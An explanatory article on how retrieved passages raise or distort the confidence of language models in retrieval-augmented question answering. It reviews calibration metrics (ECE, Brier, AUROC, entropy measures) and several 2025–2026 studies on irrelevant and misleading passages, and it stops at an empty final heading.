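# How retrieved passages raise a language model's confidence in wrong answers

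## What do confidence and calibration mean when a model reads retrieved passages?

A language model can answer a factual question using only the information stored in its parameters during training. Researchers call this closed-book answering, and it goes wrong on facts that are obscure, recent or recalled incorrectly. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages from a document collection or the web and the model reads them before it answers. Chatbots that search the web work this way.

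Retrieved passages often help, but they can also be irrelevant, incomplete or false. The model's confidence matters in those cases because a user may act on an answer given with 90% confidence but double-check one given with 40%. Several studies have found that retrieved text raises a model's confidence even when the text contains nothing useful. Others have found that retrieval makes confidence match accuracy more closely, or that it makes models cautious and they decline to answer. The studies disagree partly about how models behave and partly because they use "confidence" for several different measurements.

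### From question to answer

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence that models state when retrieval goes wrong. Their description of how a model answers from retrieved passages fits most of the literature. A program called a retriever takes the question and picks a few passages (commonly three to ten) from a large collection, either by matching keywords or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The model then receives a prompt containing the passages and the question, and it produces an answer and, if the prompt calls for one, a confidence score.

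That chain does not guarantee good passages. Liu and colleagues sort passages into four kinds by what they offer the reader, and one of their test questions can illustrate all four. The question is which planet Maggie's real father comes from in the "Starship Poopers" segment of *The Simpsons*. He is an alien named Kang, and the answer is Rigel VII.

A *supporting* passage, often called "gold" in papers, backs the correct answer. Here it is an episode summary that gives Rigel VII as Kang's home. A *misleading* passage, often called "counterfactual", backs a wrong answer. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write these, including one that gives Kang's home as Omicron Persei 8. A *related* passage, such as a paragraph about the other characters Kang's voice actor plays, is on the subject but does not contain the answer. An *irrelevant* passage, such as a sourdough recipe, has no bearing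 on the question.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered "Omicron Persei 8" when its prompt contained the supporting passage and two misleading ones. It gave its confidence as 80%, although it mentioned in its explanation that the passages disagreed.

Papers use these labels differently. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) call some documents "irrelevant" even though they chose them to be similar to the question in wording and meaning, so that they would be hard to dismiss. Most of those documents are probably more like the paragraph about the voice actor than the sourdough recipe.

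### Three ways to read a model's confidence

*Token-level confidence* comes from the model's own arithmetic. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the N tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

If "Rigel VII" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.65. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its N-th root, where N is the number of tokens. Here that gives about 0.87. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) also tests a refinement that gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the answer's meaning.

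*Sampling-based confidence* doesn't require access to those probabilities. The experimenter runs the same prompt many times, with some randomness in word choice, and measures how much the answers agree. Zhou and colleagues draw 16 answers and use the share that match the most common one. If 12 of the 16 are Rigel VII, confidence is 0.75. They also try subtracting the share of the second most common answer. If that answer appears 3 times, confidence is 0.56.

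A few popular measures combine the two approaches. Predictive entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of several sampled answers. Semantic entropy is similar, but is calculated after merging answers that mean the same thing. Both measure uncertainty, so lower values mean higher confidence. Both can also exceed 1, so readers can't interpret them directly as percentages.

*Stated confidence* is the percentage a model writes next to its answer when prompted. It is the simplest measure of confidence to collect, and it works on any chatbot, including those whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

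There is also P(True), which Liu and colleagues use for comparison and credit to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The model looks at its own answer and judges whether it is true, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

This measure also uses token probabilities, but for a verdict about the answer. A model can assign a high probability to "Rigel VII" when answering and still assign a high probability to "False" when judging that answer.

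### Calibration, with ten questions

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that of all the answers given at 70%, about 70% are right. The commonest measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence (ten bins, in the work of Liu and colleagues), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of answers n:

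ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared gap between each answer's confidence c and its outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

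Take an invented case in which a model answers ten questions three times over and gives all ten answers the same confidence each time.

| Condition | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| With irrelevant passages | 0.8 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| With supporting passages | 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

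A rise in confidence is not by itself an error. The largest rise, from 0.5 to 0.9, does no harm because accuracy rises by the same amount. Irrelevant passages raise confidence less, but they leave the model 80% sure and right only 40% of the time, a gap of 0.4. Liu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory.

The table also shows that ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When the model answers from memory, its ECE is a perfect zero, but its confidence is useless for telling them apart. Suppose it had instead given 0.9 to the five right answers and 0.1 to the five wrong ones. Anyone who had to rely on the answers would prefer that model, but its ECE would be worse, at 0.1. Its AUROC would improve to 1 and its Brier score to 0.01.

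AUROC can vary widely between question sets, even for one model. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports 0.891 on one set, 0.781 on another, and 0.506 on a hard medical set where the model got only 14.8% right without retrieval. The model's confidence on the medical set barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The paper describes the 0.781 as good calibration, but AUROC cannot establish that, because halving every confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged and can change ECE a great deal.

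The choice of confidence measure matters as much. In a closed-book test on English questions, Zhou and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.127 when they measured confidence by agreement between sampled answers. When they had the model state its confidence, the score ranged from 0.225 to 0.445 across four prompts.

Smaller choices about grading, refusals and sample size also affect calibration results. Liu and colleagues count an answer as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, whereas Soudani and colleagues require an exact match, so a correct answer given in a full sentence is marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues leave refusals out of their calibration figures, so a model that declines the hard questions is scored only on the rest. For their own data, Liu and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of about 0.035 on sets of 800 questions and 0.08 on a set of 150, so a difference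 of a few hundredths on the smaller set means little.

### Two failures under one name

With the irrelevant passages, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the invented example went from 0 to 0.4. Confidence rose by 0.3 and accuracy fell by 0.1, and the two add up:

change in overconfidence = change in confidence − change in accuracy

Most of the damage there is *confidence inflation*, a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. But ECE can also rise because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. Suppose we start with the supporting passages, where the model is 90% confident and gets nine of ten answers right, and add misleading ones. If the number of right answers drops to four and confidence stays at 0.9, ECE goes from 0 to 0.5, the worst result so far.

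Both patterns appear in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Average stated confidence rose when they put related or irrelevant passages next to a supporting one. With misleading passages, it stayed about level while calibration got much worse. They reasonably call both overconfidence, since confidence ends up above accuracy either way, but the two problems need different fixes. If adding a bread recipe raises a model's confidence, the model needs to ignore the recipe, whereas a model given two incompatible accounts of Kang's home planet needs to detect the contradiction and lower its confidence. Readers can't distinguish these cases from ECE alone, so papers have to report average confidence and accuracy separately.

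A claim that passages raise or lower confidence also needs a stated baseline. Soudani and colleagues compare answers given with passages to answers given without them. In their controlled tests, Liu and colleagues instead use a prompt with only the supporting passage as the baseline. The choice can reverse the direction of the effect. In the table of ten questions, irrelevant passages raise confidence by 0.3 compared with the closed-book row and lower it by 0.1 compared with the supporting row.

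*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026), a small workshop study built on 100 questions about common misconceptions, uses "confidence inflation" in yet another sense, to describe the tone of wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets a hand-assigned score of 0 if it hedges, 1 if it sounds neutral and 2 if it is assertive. Inflation is the average score for wrong answers given with misleading passages minus the average for wrong answers given with correct ones. The study counts only questions that the model got right from memory. With only misleading passages in the prompt, inflation was 1.61 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

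Those differences are very large for a scale that stops at 2. They imply that wrong answers given with correct passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most of them were hedges. An automatic search supplied the "correct" passages, and some may not have contained the answer, so the comparison is probably largely between assertive mistakes and cautious non-answers. That comparison is useful, but it does not measure a change in probability and should not be grouped with results that do.

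### What the passages say and what is true

When a model reads a passage about Omicron Persei 8 and then answers "Omicron Persei 8" with high confidence, that confidence might be about what the passage says or about where Kang comes from, and it is not obvious which.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep these apart. A claim is *faithful* if the retrieved passages entail it, and *factual* if established knowledge supports it. With only the misleading passage in the prompt, "Omicron Persei 8" is faithful and false, while "Rigel VII" is unfaithful and true. (A misleading passage may even be what some researchers call sufficient context, enough for a plausible, definite answer whether or not that answer is true.) Accurate passages are no guarantee either, as the model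 may pick the wrong name out of them. The probability that a claim is true then splits in two:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance the passages support a claim, but only 20% of claims supported by such passages are true, while claims from the model's memory are true half the time. The chance that the claim is true is then 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 22%, but a confidence score that tracks the passages' support for it would be near 95%. Token-level confidence seems especially prone to this error, because names in the prompt are easy to copy.

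*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses "faithful" in a second sense, unrelated to passages. In this sense, a response is faithful when the firmness of its wording matches the model's confidence as measured by sampling.

Soudani and colleagues give five rules for how a model's uncertainty should change when it reads a retrieved passage. If the model keeps its answer, its uncertainty should fall when the passage supports that answer and rise when the passage contradicts it. If the model switches from an answer the passage contradicts to one the passage supports, it should be less uncertain of the new answer than it was of the old one. If it switches from a supported answer to a contradicted one, it should be more uncertain. If the passage has nothing to do with the question and the answer stays the same, uncertainty should stay roughly the same.

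The rules assume that the passages are true and do not contradict one another. Without that assumption, following the rules about support would mean trusting whatever the retriever found, and the Omicron Persei 8 passage would justify more confidence in a wrong answer. The rule about unrelated passages holds either way, because a sourdough recipe is no evidence about Kang's home planet, whether or not the recipe is accurate.

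## Do uninformative passages raise token-level and sampling-based confidence?

Soudani and colleagues tested whether an unrelated passage leaves a model's uncertainty unchanged. They asked two models the same questions with no passage, with a random passage, with passages from three ordinary search systems, and with a supporting passage. Uncertainty usually fell when the model read the random passage. Much of that fall probably occurred because the model stopped guessing and gave the same non-answer every time, not because it grew more confident in a mistake.

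### The experiment

The researchers ran the experiment once on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B v0.3, using about 3,000 questions from each of three public datasets: NQ-open (real Google queries), TriviaQA (quiz questions) and PopQA (questions that lean towards obscure people, places and works). For each question and condition, they graded the model's most likely answer by exact match. They also had the model generate ten more answers with some randomness in word choice, and computed uncertainty from those ten.

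The comparison changes the instructions as well as the passage. The prompt without a passage only told the model to answer the question. The prompt with a passage told the model that it must respond in at most ten tokens, using either the document or its memory. The study did not test the longer prompt with an empty document.

### How to score ten answers

With ten sampled answers, the formula for predictive entropy is:

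PE = −(1/10) × Σ ln P(answer | prompt)

A score of 1.29 means the probabilities have a geometric mean of about 28%, and a score of 0.34 means about 71%. The drawback of predictive entropy is that it also depends on wording. If a model splits its probability between "Rigel VII" and "the planet Rigel VII", its predictive entropy goes up even though both are the same answer.

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping such answers first. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes the usual test, in which two answers share a group if each entails the other. The method adds up the probabilities within each group before taking logarithms. Soudani and colleagues judge entailment with a small language model trained for that task.

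The remaining three measures use only how far the answers agree, not their probabilities. They are based on a graph in which each of the ten answers is a point, and the line between each pair has a strength from 0 to 1 according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

- The *degree* measure is the average disagreement over all 100 ordered pairs, counting each answer's pairing with itself. If seven answers are Rigel VII and three are Omicron Persei 8, 42 of the 100 pairs disagree and the score is 0.42.
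- The *eigenvalue* measure is roughly a count of distinct answers. It rescales the table of similarities by each answer's total similarity to the others and adds up the positive eigenvalues of the result. When the answers fall into clean groups, each group adds exactly 1. The seven-to-three split therefore scores 2, ten identical answers score 1, and ten unrelated answers score 10.
- *Eccentricity* uses the same graph to place the answers on a kind of map, then measures how far they lie from their centre.

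All three scores depend on whether the answers agree and not at all on what they agree about.

### What the random passage did

The table gives average uncertainty with no passage, with a random passage and with a supporting one.

| Model and questions | Predictive entropy: none / random / supporting | Eigenvalue measure: none / random / supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, PopQA | 1.29 / 1.11 / 0.34 | 4.25 / 2.28 / 1.17 |
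| Llama2-chat, NQ-open | 1.98 / 1.92 / 1.19 | 3.06 / 2.48 / 1.21 |
| Llama2-chat, TriviaQA | 1.14 / 1.42 / 0.96 | 2.52 / 2.21 / 1.68 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 / 0.94 / 0.51 | 4.18 / 1.08 / 1.08 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 1.98 / 1.28 / 1.32 | 2.83 / 1.49 / 1.37 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 / 1.08 / 0.74 | 2.04 / 1.65 / 1.41 |

The effects are largest on PopQA. Llama2-chat gave about four distinct answers per ten samples with no passage, and about two with a random passage unrelated to the question. Mistral's degree score fell from 0.48 with no passage to 0.05 with a random one, about as low as the scores of 0.05 to 0.07 with passages from the search systems. One differing answer among ten gives a score of 0.18, so nearly all of Mistral's answers must have agreed on most questions.

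In Soudani and colleagues' experiments, whether a random passage made the models more confident depended on the measure. All three uncertainty measures based on agreement between answers fell in all six pairings of model and question set, but predictive entropy fell significantly in only three. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy rose for both models. Their answers there agreed more in meaning, but the average probability of each answer went down. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that adding any context lowers uncertainty.

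### The five axioms

An average combines questions where a passage should lower uncertainty with questions where it should raise it. Soudani and colleagues separate the two with five rules, which they call axioms. The next table gives an example of each axiom, adapted from the paper, and the results for Llama2-chat on PopQA. For the first four axioms, the passages came from Contriever, a search system that matches by meaning. For the fifth, they were random. The question in the first four examples is what Manchester United's stadium is called.

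| Axiom | Example | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Eigenvalue measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | The model answers "Old Trafford" with and without the passage, which agrees | Fall | 0.74 → 0.41 | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| 2. Negatively consistent | It answers "Wembley" both times, and the passage gives Old Trafford | Rise | 0.82 → 0.59 (not significant) | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| 3. Positively changed | It switches from "Wembley" to "Old Trafford", as the passage says | Fall | 1.42 → 0.30 | 4.73 → 1.11 |
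| 4. Negatively changed | It switches from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley", against the passage | Rise | 1.01 → 0.56 (not significant) | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| 5. Neutrally consistent | It names the same author for *The Origin of Species* beside an unrelated passage | Stay about the same | 0.90 → 0.91 | 2.27 → 2.22 (not significant) |

Axioms 1 and 3 mostly hold, but Axioms 2 and 4 fail, especially on the eigenvalue measure. When Llama2-chat kept a wrong answer, the eigenvalue measure rose on only 7% of questions. When the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one, it rose on 21%. Predictive entropy rose more often, on 42% and 38% of questions respectively, but still less than half the time.

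TriviaQA is an exception here too. When the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one on that dataset, predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36 for Llama2-chat and from 0.83 to 1.14 for Mistral, as axiom 4 requires. Both models therefore put less probability on the wrong answers than on the right answers they had given before.

These results come from small groups of questions. The published percentages imply that Llama2-chat kept a wrong answer on 73 of the 3,000 PopQA questions and switched away from a right one on 131. Axioms 1 to 4 together cover 1,076 questions. On nearly all the rest, the model changed one wrong answer to another, a case the axioms don't cover.

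Axiom 5 is awkward to score because it asks for no change. Soudani and colleagues count a measure as passing when the difference isn't statistically significant, and by that standard every measure passes for Mistral on PopQA. Yet Mistral's eccentricity score there went from 0.06 to 0.36, a sixfold rise. A rise that large usually misses significance only when very few questions lie behind it, so the pass means little. (The researchers also use the axioms to build a correction for uncertainty scores.)

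### Kept answers and changed answers

The results for axiom 5 complicate the main finding. When adding a random passage did not change Llama2-chat's answer, its uncertainty mostly rose slightly. Predictive entropy increased from 2.07 to 2.25 on NQ-open and from 0.87 to 1.16 on TriviaQA, but barely changed on PopQA, from 0.897 to 0.909.

But average predictive entropy over all PopQA questions fell by 0.18. If s is the share of questions on which the model kept its answer, the overall change breaks down like this:

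overall change = s × (change where the answer stayed) + (1 − s) × (change where the answer changed)

The first term is slightly positive, so the second must account for the whole fall, and uncertainty on the changed answers must have dropped by more than 0.18. The eigenvalue measure shows a sharper contrast, falling by 1.97 overall but by only 0.05 where the answer stayed the same. The random passage led Llama2-chat to give other answers, which it gave more consistently, without making it surer of the answers it already had.

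Mistral is a partial exception to this pattern. On NQ-open, its predictive entropy fell from 2.23 to 1.78 even when its answer stayed the same, but its degree score rose slightly on the same questions. On TriviaQA, its uncertainty on unchanged answers rose by every measure.

The "changed" category also includes answers that differ only in wording. The researchers compare answers by exact match, so a model that goes from "Kang comes from Rigel VII" to "Rigel VII" has changed its answer. Such changes are likely because only the prompt with a passage limits the answer's length. Shorter answers also leave less room for variation, so some of the fall in uncertainty may come from the instructions. But brevity is unlikely to explain most of it. If a model's answers vary among four possible directors of an obscure film, a length limit shouldn't make it settle on one.

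### Ten identical refusals

After reading an irrelevant passage, a model might reply ten times in a row that the document doesn't contain the answer. Those replies would form a single group and score 1 on the eigenvalue measure and 0 on the degree measure, the lowest possible uncertainty on both. Exact match would mark them wrong, so a model that repeatedly admitted ignorance would look confident and mistaken. The averages that Soudani and colleagues report do not separate refusals from answers.

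A rough calculation shows how many refusals it would take. Suppose that a random passage turns some share of PopQA questions into unanimous refusals and leaves the rest at their old average. Mistral's fall from 4.18 to 1.08 would then require refusals on about 97% of questions, and Llama2-chat's fall from 4.25 to 2.28 would require about 61%. (This assumes that the refused questions had average disagreement to begin with, which may not be true.)

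A figure of 97% sounds absurd until one looks at newer models. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, took 200 questions from each of four sets, gave models a single passage, and had another model sort the replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining. Their random passages were search results for some other question in the same set. They split the questions into "easy" ones, which a model could answer from memory, and "hard" ones, which it couldn't. With a random passage, this is what happened on PopQA:

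| Model | Abstained, easy | Abstained, hard | Correct, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 94.7% | 92.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 4.3% | 4.9% | 71.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, instruction-tuned | 98.8% | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, base | 0.5% | 0.5% | 74.0% |

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow requests. This training seems to have taught both models to refuse when a passage is useless, even on questions they could have answered from memory. Llama 4 Scout refused less often on TriviaQA, on 59% of easy questions and 79% of hard ones. Consistent with this, the agreement measures in the older study fell less on TriviaQA than on PopQA, but they also had less room to fall, and Gemma refused almost everything on both sets.

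*I Don't Know* (2026) found much the same on a small scale. It tested its four systems on 30 questions each, supplying only irrelevant passages. The systems replied "I don't know", with an explanation, in 114 of 120 runs using a GPT model and in all 120 using a Mistral model.

Mistral's scores from the earlier experiment are consistent with this. On PopQA, its eigenvalue score was 1.08 with either a random or a supporting passage, so its answers agreed in meaning equally well. Its predictive entropy was higher with the random passage, 0.94 compared with 0.51. Ten differently worded versions of "the document does not mention this" would produce this combination, because they share a meaning but vary in phrasing.

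Refusals probably explain most of the PopQA result, at least for Mistral, but there are reasons to doubt this. The prompt used by Soudani and colleagues required an answer and explicitly allowed the model to use its memory, which should discourage refusals. "Mistral-7B v0.3" is also the name of both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, and the base models that Yeh and Li tested hardly ever refused on PopQA. Yeh and Li also did not measure agreement between repeated answers. A model that copied the same irrelevant name from the passage ten times would look as unanimous as one that refused ten times, but the copying would be a case of confidence inflation. Reading a few hundred of the sampled answers could settle the question.

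### What refusals can't explain

A switch to refusals can't explain the failures of axiom 2, because in those cases the model gave the same wrong answer before and after reading a retrieved passage. Its samples still agreed with each other more after it read the passage. With Contriever's passages, Llama2-chat's eigenvalue score, which is lower when samples agree more, fell from 2.45 to 1.38 on NQ-open, from 2.27 to 1.70 on TriviaQA and from 2.09 to 1.27 on PopQA.

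The change of prompt doesn't explain this well either. With the same instructions and random passages, Llama2-chat's eigenvalue score on the answers it kept rose on two question sets and stayed about level on the third. This is a fairly good control, although it mixes right and wrong answers. Something in the retrieved passages themselves seems to have made the model more consistent in its mistakes.

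Some of those passages may have supported the wrong answer, which would explain the higher confidence. In their main test, Soudani and colleagues assume, without checking, that a passage contradicts any answer that doesn't match the reference. This isn't guaranteed for passages returned by a search system. But they also ran a version that used a classifier to identify passages that contradicted the answer. The eigenvalue measure still fell when the model kept an answer that the passage contradicted, from 2.61 to 1.46 on NQ-open and from 2.02 to 1.18 on PopQA. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the classifier also makes errors.

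The evidence that Contriever's passages made Llama2-chat more certain of answers it had already got wrong comes from sampling-based confidence. Predictive entropy shows a much weaker effect. When the model kept a wrong answer, entropy fell slightly on all three datasets, but none of the falls was significant. The axiom still fails, because entropy should have risen.

Passages that resemble the question look more dangerous than unrelated text. When a search engine chose passages for their similarity to the question and they failed to correct Llama2-chat, they made it more consistent in its error. Unrelated text mostly seems to have changed what the models said.

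### Evidence from newer models

Both models are small and old. Llama 2 dates from July 2023 and this version of Mistral-7B from May 2024. Soudani and colleagues chose them because earlier papers on uncertainty had used them. This makes the comparison with those papers fair, but the results are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

A proper replication would measure the same model's uncertainty with no passage and with a random one. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) defines the right quantity and calls it information gain:

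information gain = uncertainty without the passage − uncertainty with it

The gain is positive when a passage makes the model more certain and can be negative when a passage introduces competing answers. The method uses this score to judge which passages are worth keeping, not to estimate the average effect of irrelevant ones. The other recent studies each cover part of the comparison.

Yeh and Li included a no-passage baseline, but they measured token-level confidence only with supporting passages, and only on questions that a model got right both with and without the passage. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B on four question sets, and the supporting passage significantly raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in seven of the twelve comparisons. In four others, any change was a decrease. The gains were clear on TriviaQA and mostly absent on NQ-open.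 Llama2-chat's predictive entropy on answers it kept and got right showed the opposite pattern, improving on NQ-open and slightly worsening on TriviaQA with Contriever's passages. Because a passage containing the answer doesn't reliably raise token-level confidence in newer models, it isn't safe to assume that a random one does.

*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty with retrieval, added ten random documents to the ten that each system had already retrieved. It measured uncertainty by how many possible answers a model couldn't rule out. Confidence and accuracy dropped sharply for most systems on two of three tasks, but confidence hardly changed on the third, which the models could already do well without help. These results are compatible with the older study because the baseline here is a prompt already full of retrieved documents. Random text can dilute the useful passages and lower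 confidence from that baseline, even if the same text on its own would raise confidence above the closed-book level.

Two other studies test whether token-level confidence can still flag errors once passages are in the prompt. *INTRYGUE* (2026) scored each response by its most uncertain token and compared responses that stuck to the source text with ones that made things up. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily. This overlap is weak evidence that passages inflate confidence, since the measure might work just as badly without them.

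*LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied misleading passages rather than uninformative ones, but its results show the size of effect to expect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, answered 5,008 questions from five sets, reading ten candidate passages one at a time. The entropy of its probabilities for the first answer token, a measure of how widely they were spread, averaged 1.22 for passages that two other models labeled misleading and 1.33 for the rest, so the model was slightly more certain after reading a misleading passage.

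The gap matters when a system picks the answer the model is most certain of, meaning the one with the lowest entropy. That rule selected a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, against 28.9% for a random choice among the ten. It did worse than chance on three question sets, better on SQuAD (24.7% against 27.2%) and about the same on TriviaQA. Overall, it still found better answers than trusting the top search result, but 59.6% of the answers it chose failed an exact-match check.

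## How do unhelpful passages change the confidence a model states?

Chatbot users don't see the model's token probabilities and rarely ask it the same question ten times, but they can ask how sure it is. Liu and colleagues tested how unhelpful passages affect the percentage the model states in reply, and found that misleading passages harmed calibration far more than irrelevant or related ones did.

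### Results with real search results

The researchers tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other two were a Llama and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1.

The questions came from four public sets. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, and HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from two articles. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that require reasoning steps the question doesn't spell out, such as whether the box office receipts of the 2017 film *Wonder Woman* would cover the cost of a Boeing 737. Bamboogle is a small set of hard two-step questions.

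For each question, the model read three passages retrieved from Wikipedia, in random order. The two search systems were BM25, which matches keywords, and Contriever. The model was prompted to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

| Model | Average ECE: BM25 / Contriever | Average AUROC: BM25 / Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.409 / 0.423 | 0.571 / 0.552 |
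| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.438 / 0.489 | 0.680 / 0.635 |
| DeepSeek's Llama | 0.448 / 0.454 | 0.657 / 0.672 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | 0.552 / 0.583 | 0.605 / 0.613 |

Every average expected calibration error (ECE) is far above 0.25, the level that Liu and colleagues treat as unsatisfactory. ECE differed widely between datasets. It ranged from 0.167 to 0.270 on StrategyQA and from 0.566 to 0.760 on Bamboogle. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions, so guessing gets about half of them right, which limits how far confidence can exceed accuracy. The wording of the prompt mattered less. Across three prompts, the lowest average ECE for any model was 0.402.

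These results don't show that the passages caused the overconfidence, because the main table has no results without passages and small models may be overconfident anyway. An appendix gives those results, and all four models had a higher average ECE without passages than with them. To find out what unhelpful passages do, the researchers had to control what the passages contained.

### Adding two passages to a good one

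In the controlled experiment, a model read either one supporting passage or the same passage with two others, which were both irrelevant, both related or both misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages to about the same length as the supporting one. For the Boeing question, a related passage explains that the price of a 737 depends on the engines and cabin fittings, but gives no price. Gemini's instructions were to leave out anything that could hint at an answer.

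Liu and colleagues report this experiment for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek's Llama. They also put the supporting passage first, second or third. The table averages their results over these three positions and the four question sets.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE / AUROC | DeepSeek's Llama: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 0.093 / 0.684 | 0.108 / 0.653 |
| Supporting + 2 related | 0.142 / 0.580 | 0.131 / 0.598 |
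| Supporting + 2 irrelevant | 0.163 / 0.549 | 0.121 / 0.606 |
| Supporting + 2 misleading | 0.492 / 0.504 | 0.491 / 0.494 |

Average stated confidence rose for both models when the extra passages were irrelevant or related. The researchers chart this for Natural Questions and Bamboogle but don't print the values, so the size of the rise is uncertain, though it was probably modest. If Llama was already slightly overconfident with the supporting passage alone and its accuracy didn't change, a rise of about 7 percentage points would account for all the extra ECE that irrelevant passages caused.

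The effect on DeepSeek's Llama was smaller still. Irrelevant passages raised its ECE by 0.013, well within the 0.035 margin of error that Liu and colleagues give for their larger question sets. So the evidence that irrelevant passages worsen the calibration of stated confidence comes mainly from one model. AUROC fell for both models, so their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

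### Misleading passages

With misleading passages, average confidence stayed close to its level with the supporting passage alone. Liu and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions and Bamboogle rose by 31.6 percentage points for Llama and 35.1 for DeepSeek's Llama, from about 0.1 to more than 0.4. They don't give accuracy for each condition, but if confidence stayed level, accuracy must have fallen by roughly 30 points or more.

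Llama did worst on StrategyQA. When the supporting passage came first and two misleading ones followed, its ECE was 0.648 and its AUROC was 0.290. That AUROC is far below chance (0.5), which means Llama tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The yes/no format probably explains this. Two misleading passages about Kang's home planet can name different planets, but two misleading passages about a yes/no question must support the same wrong answer, so they outnumber the one passage that supports the right answer. A model that goes with the majority will be wrong, and it will be most confident on the questions where the majority looks clearest.

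The order of the passages also affected calibration. Llama's average ECE was 0.525 when the supporting passage came first and 0.445 when it came last, perhaps because the model gave more weight to later passages. When the other passages were irrelevant, the position of the supporting passage made almost no difference.

The researchers also removed the supporting passage and gave Llama three unhelpful ones. Its ECE was 0.777 with misleading passages, 0.273 with irrelevant ones and 0.258 with related ones. If Llama was overconfident at every level of confidence, then with misleading passages it stated at least 77.7% confidence on average and got at most 22.3% of the questions right.

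The other two figures are surprisingly low. Llama averaged 0.409 and 0.423 with real search results, so it was better calibrated when given three useless passages. The comparison is rough because the passages came from different places. But a bread recipe is obviously irrelevant to a question about *The Simpsons*, so a model may lower its confidence when given one, whereas the passages a search engine returns look like evidence.

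### Is it the kind of text or the amount?

Liu and colleagues conclude that extra information gives models false certainty even when it is irrelevant. But their baseline prompt has one passage, while the others have three and about three times as much text. Confidence might depend on the content of the extra passages, their number or their length.

A few more prompts could distinguish between these explanations. One could present the supporting passage with two one-sentence recipes, and another could present it with a single recipe as long as two full passages. The two short recipes should have the larger effect if the number of passages raises confidence, and the long recipe should if length does. Comparing the recipes with equally long text on the question's subject would show whether the topic matters.

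The irrelevant and related conditions have the same number of passages and about the same amount of text. Their expected calibration error (ECE) differs by only 0.02 for Llama and 0.01 for DeepSeek's Llama, in opposite directions. Topic made little difference, which fits the idea that any extra text would have a similar effect. But misleading passages did much more harm at the same length, so length can't explain the additional harm.

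Other results from the same paper suggest that more text doesn't always make models more overconfident. The researchers also tested the models on mixtures of supporting, misleading and uninformative passages. With a plain prompt on Natural Questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.465 with three passages to 0.389 with four and 0.371 with five, while Qwen's fell from 0.438 to 0.363 and then 0.322. The mix of passages may have changed as the number grew, so these results don't isolate the effect of length either. In the URAG benchmark, extra random documents also mostly lowered confidence.

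### Passages written by a model

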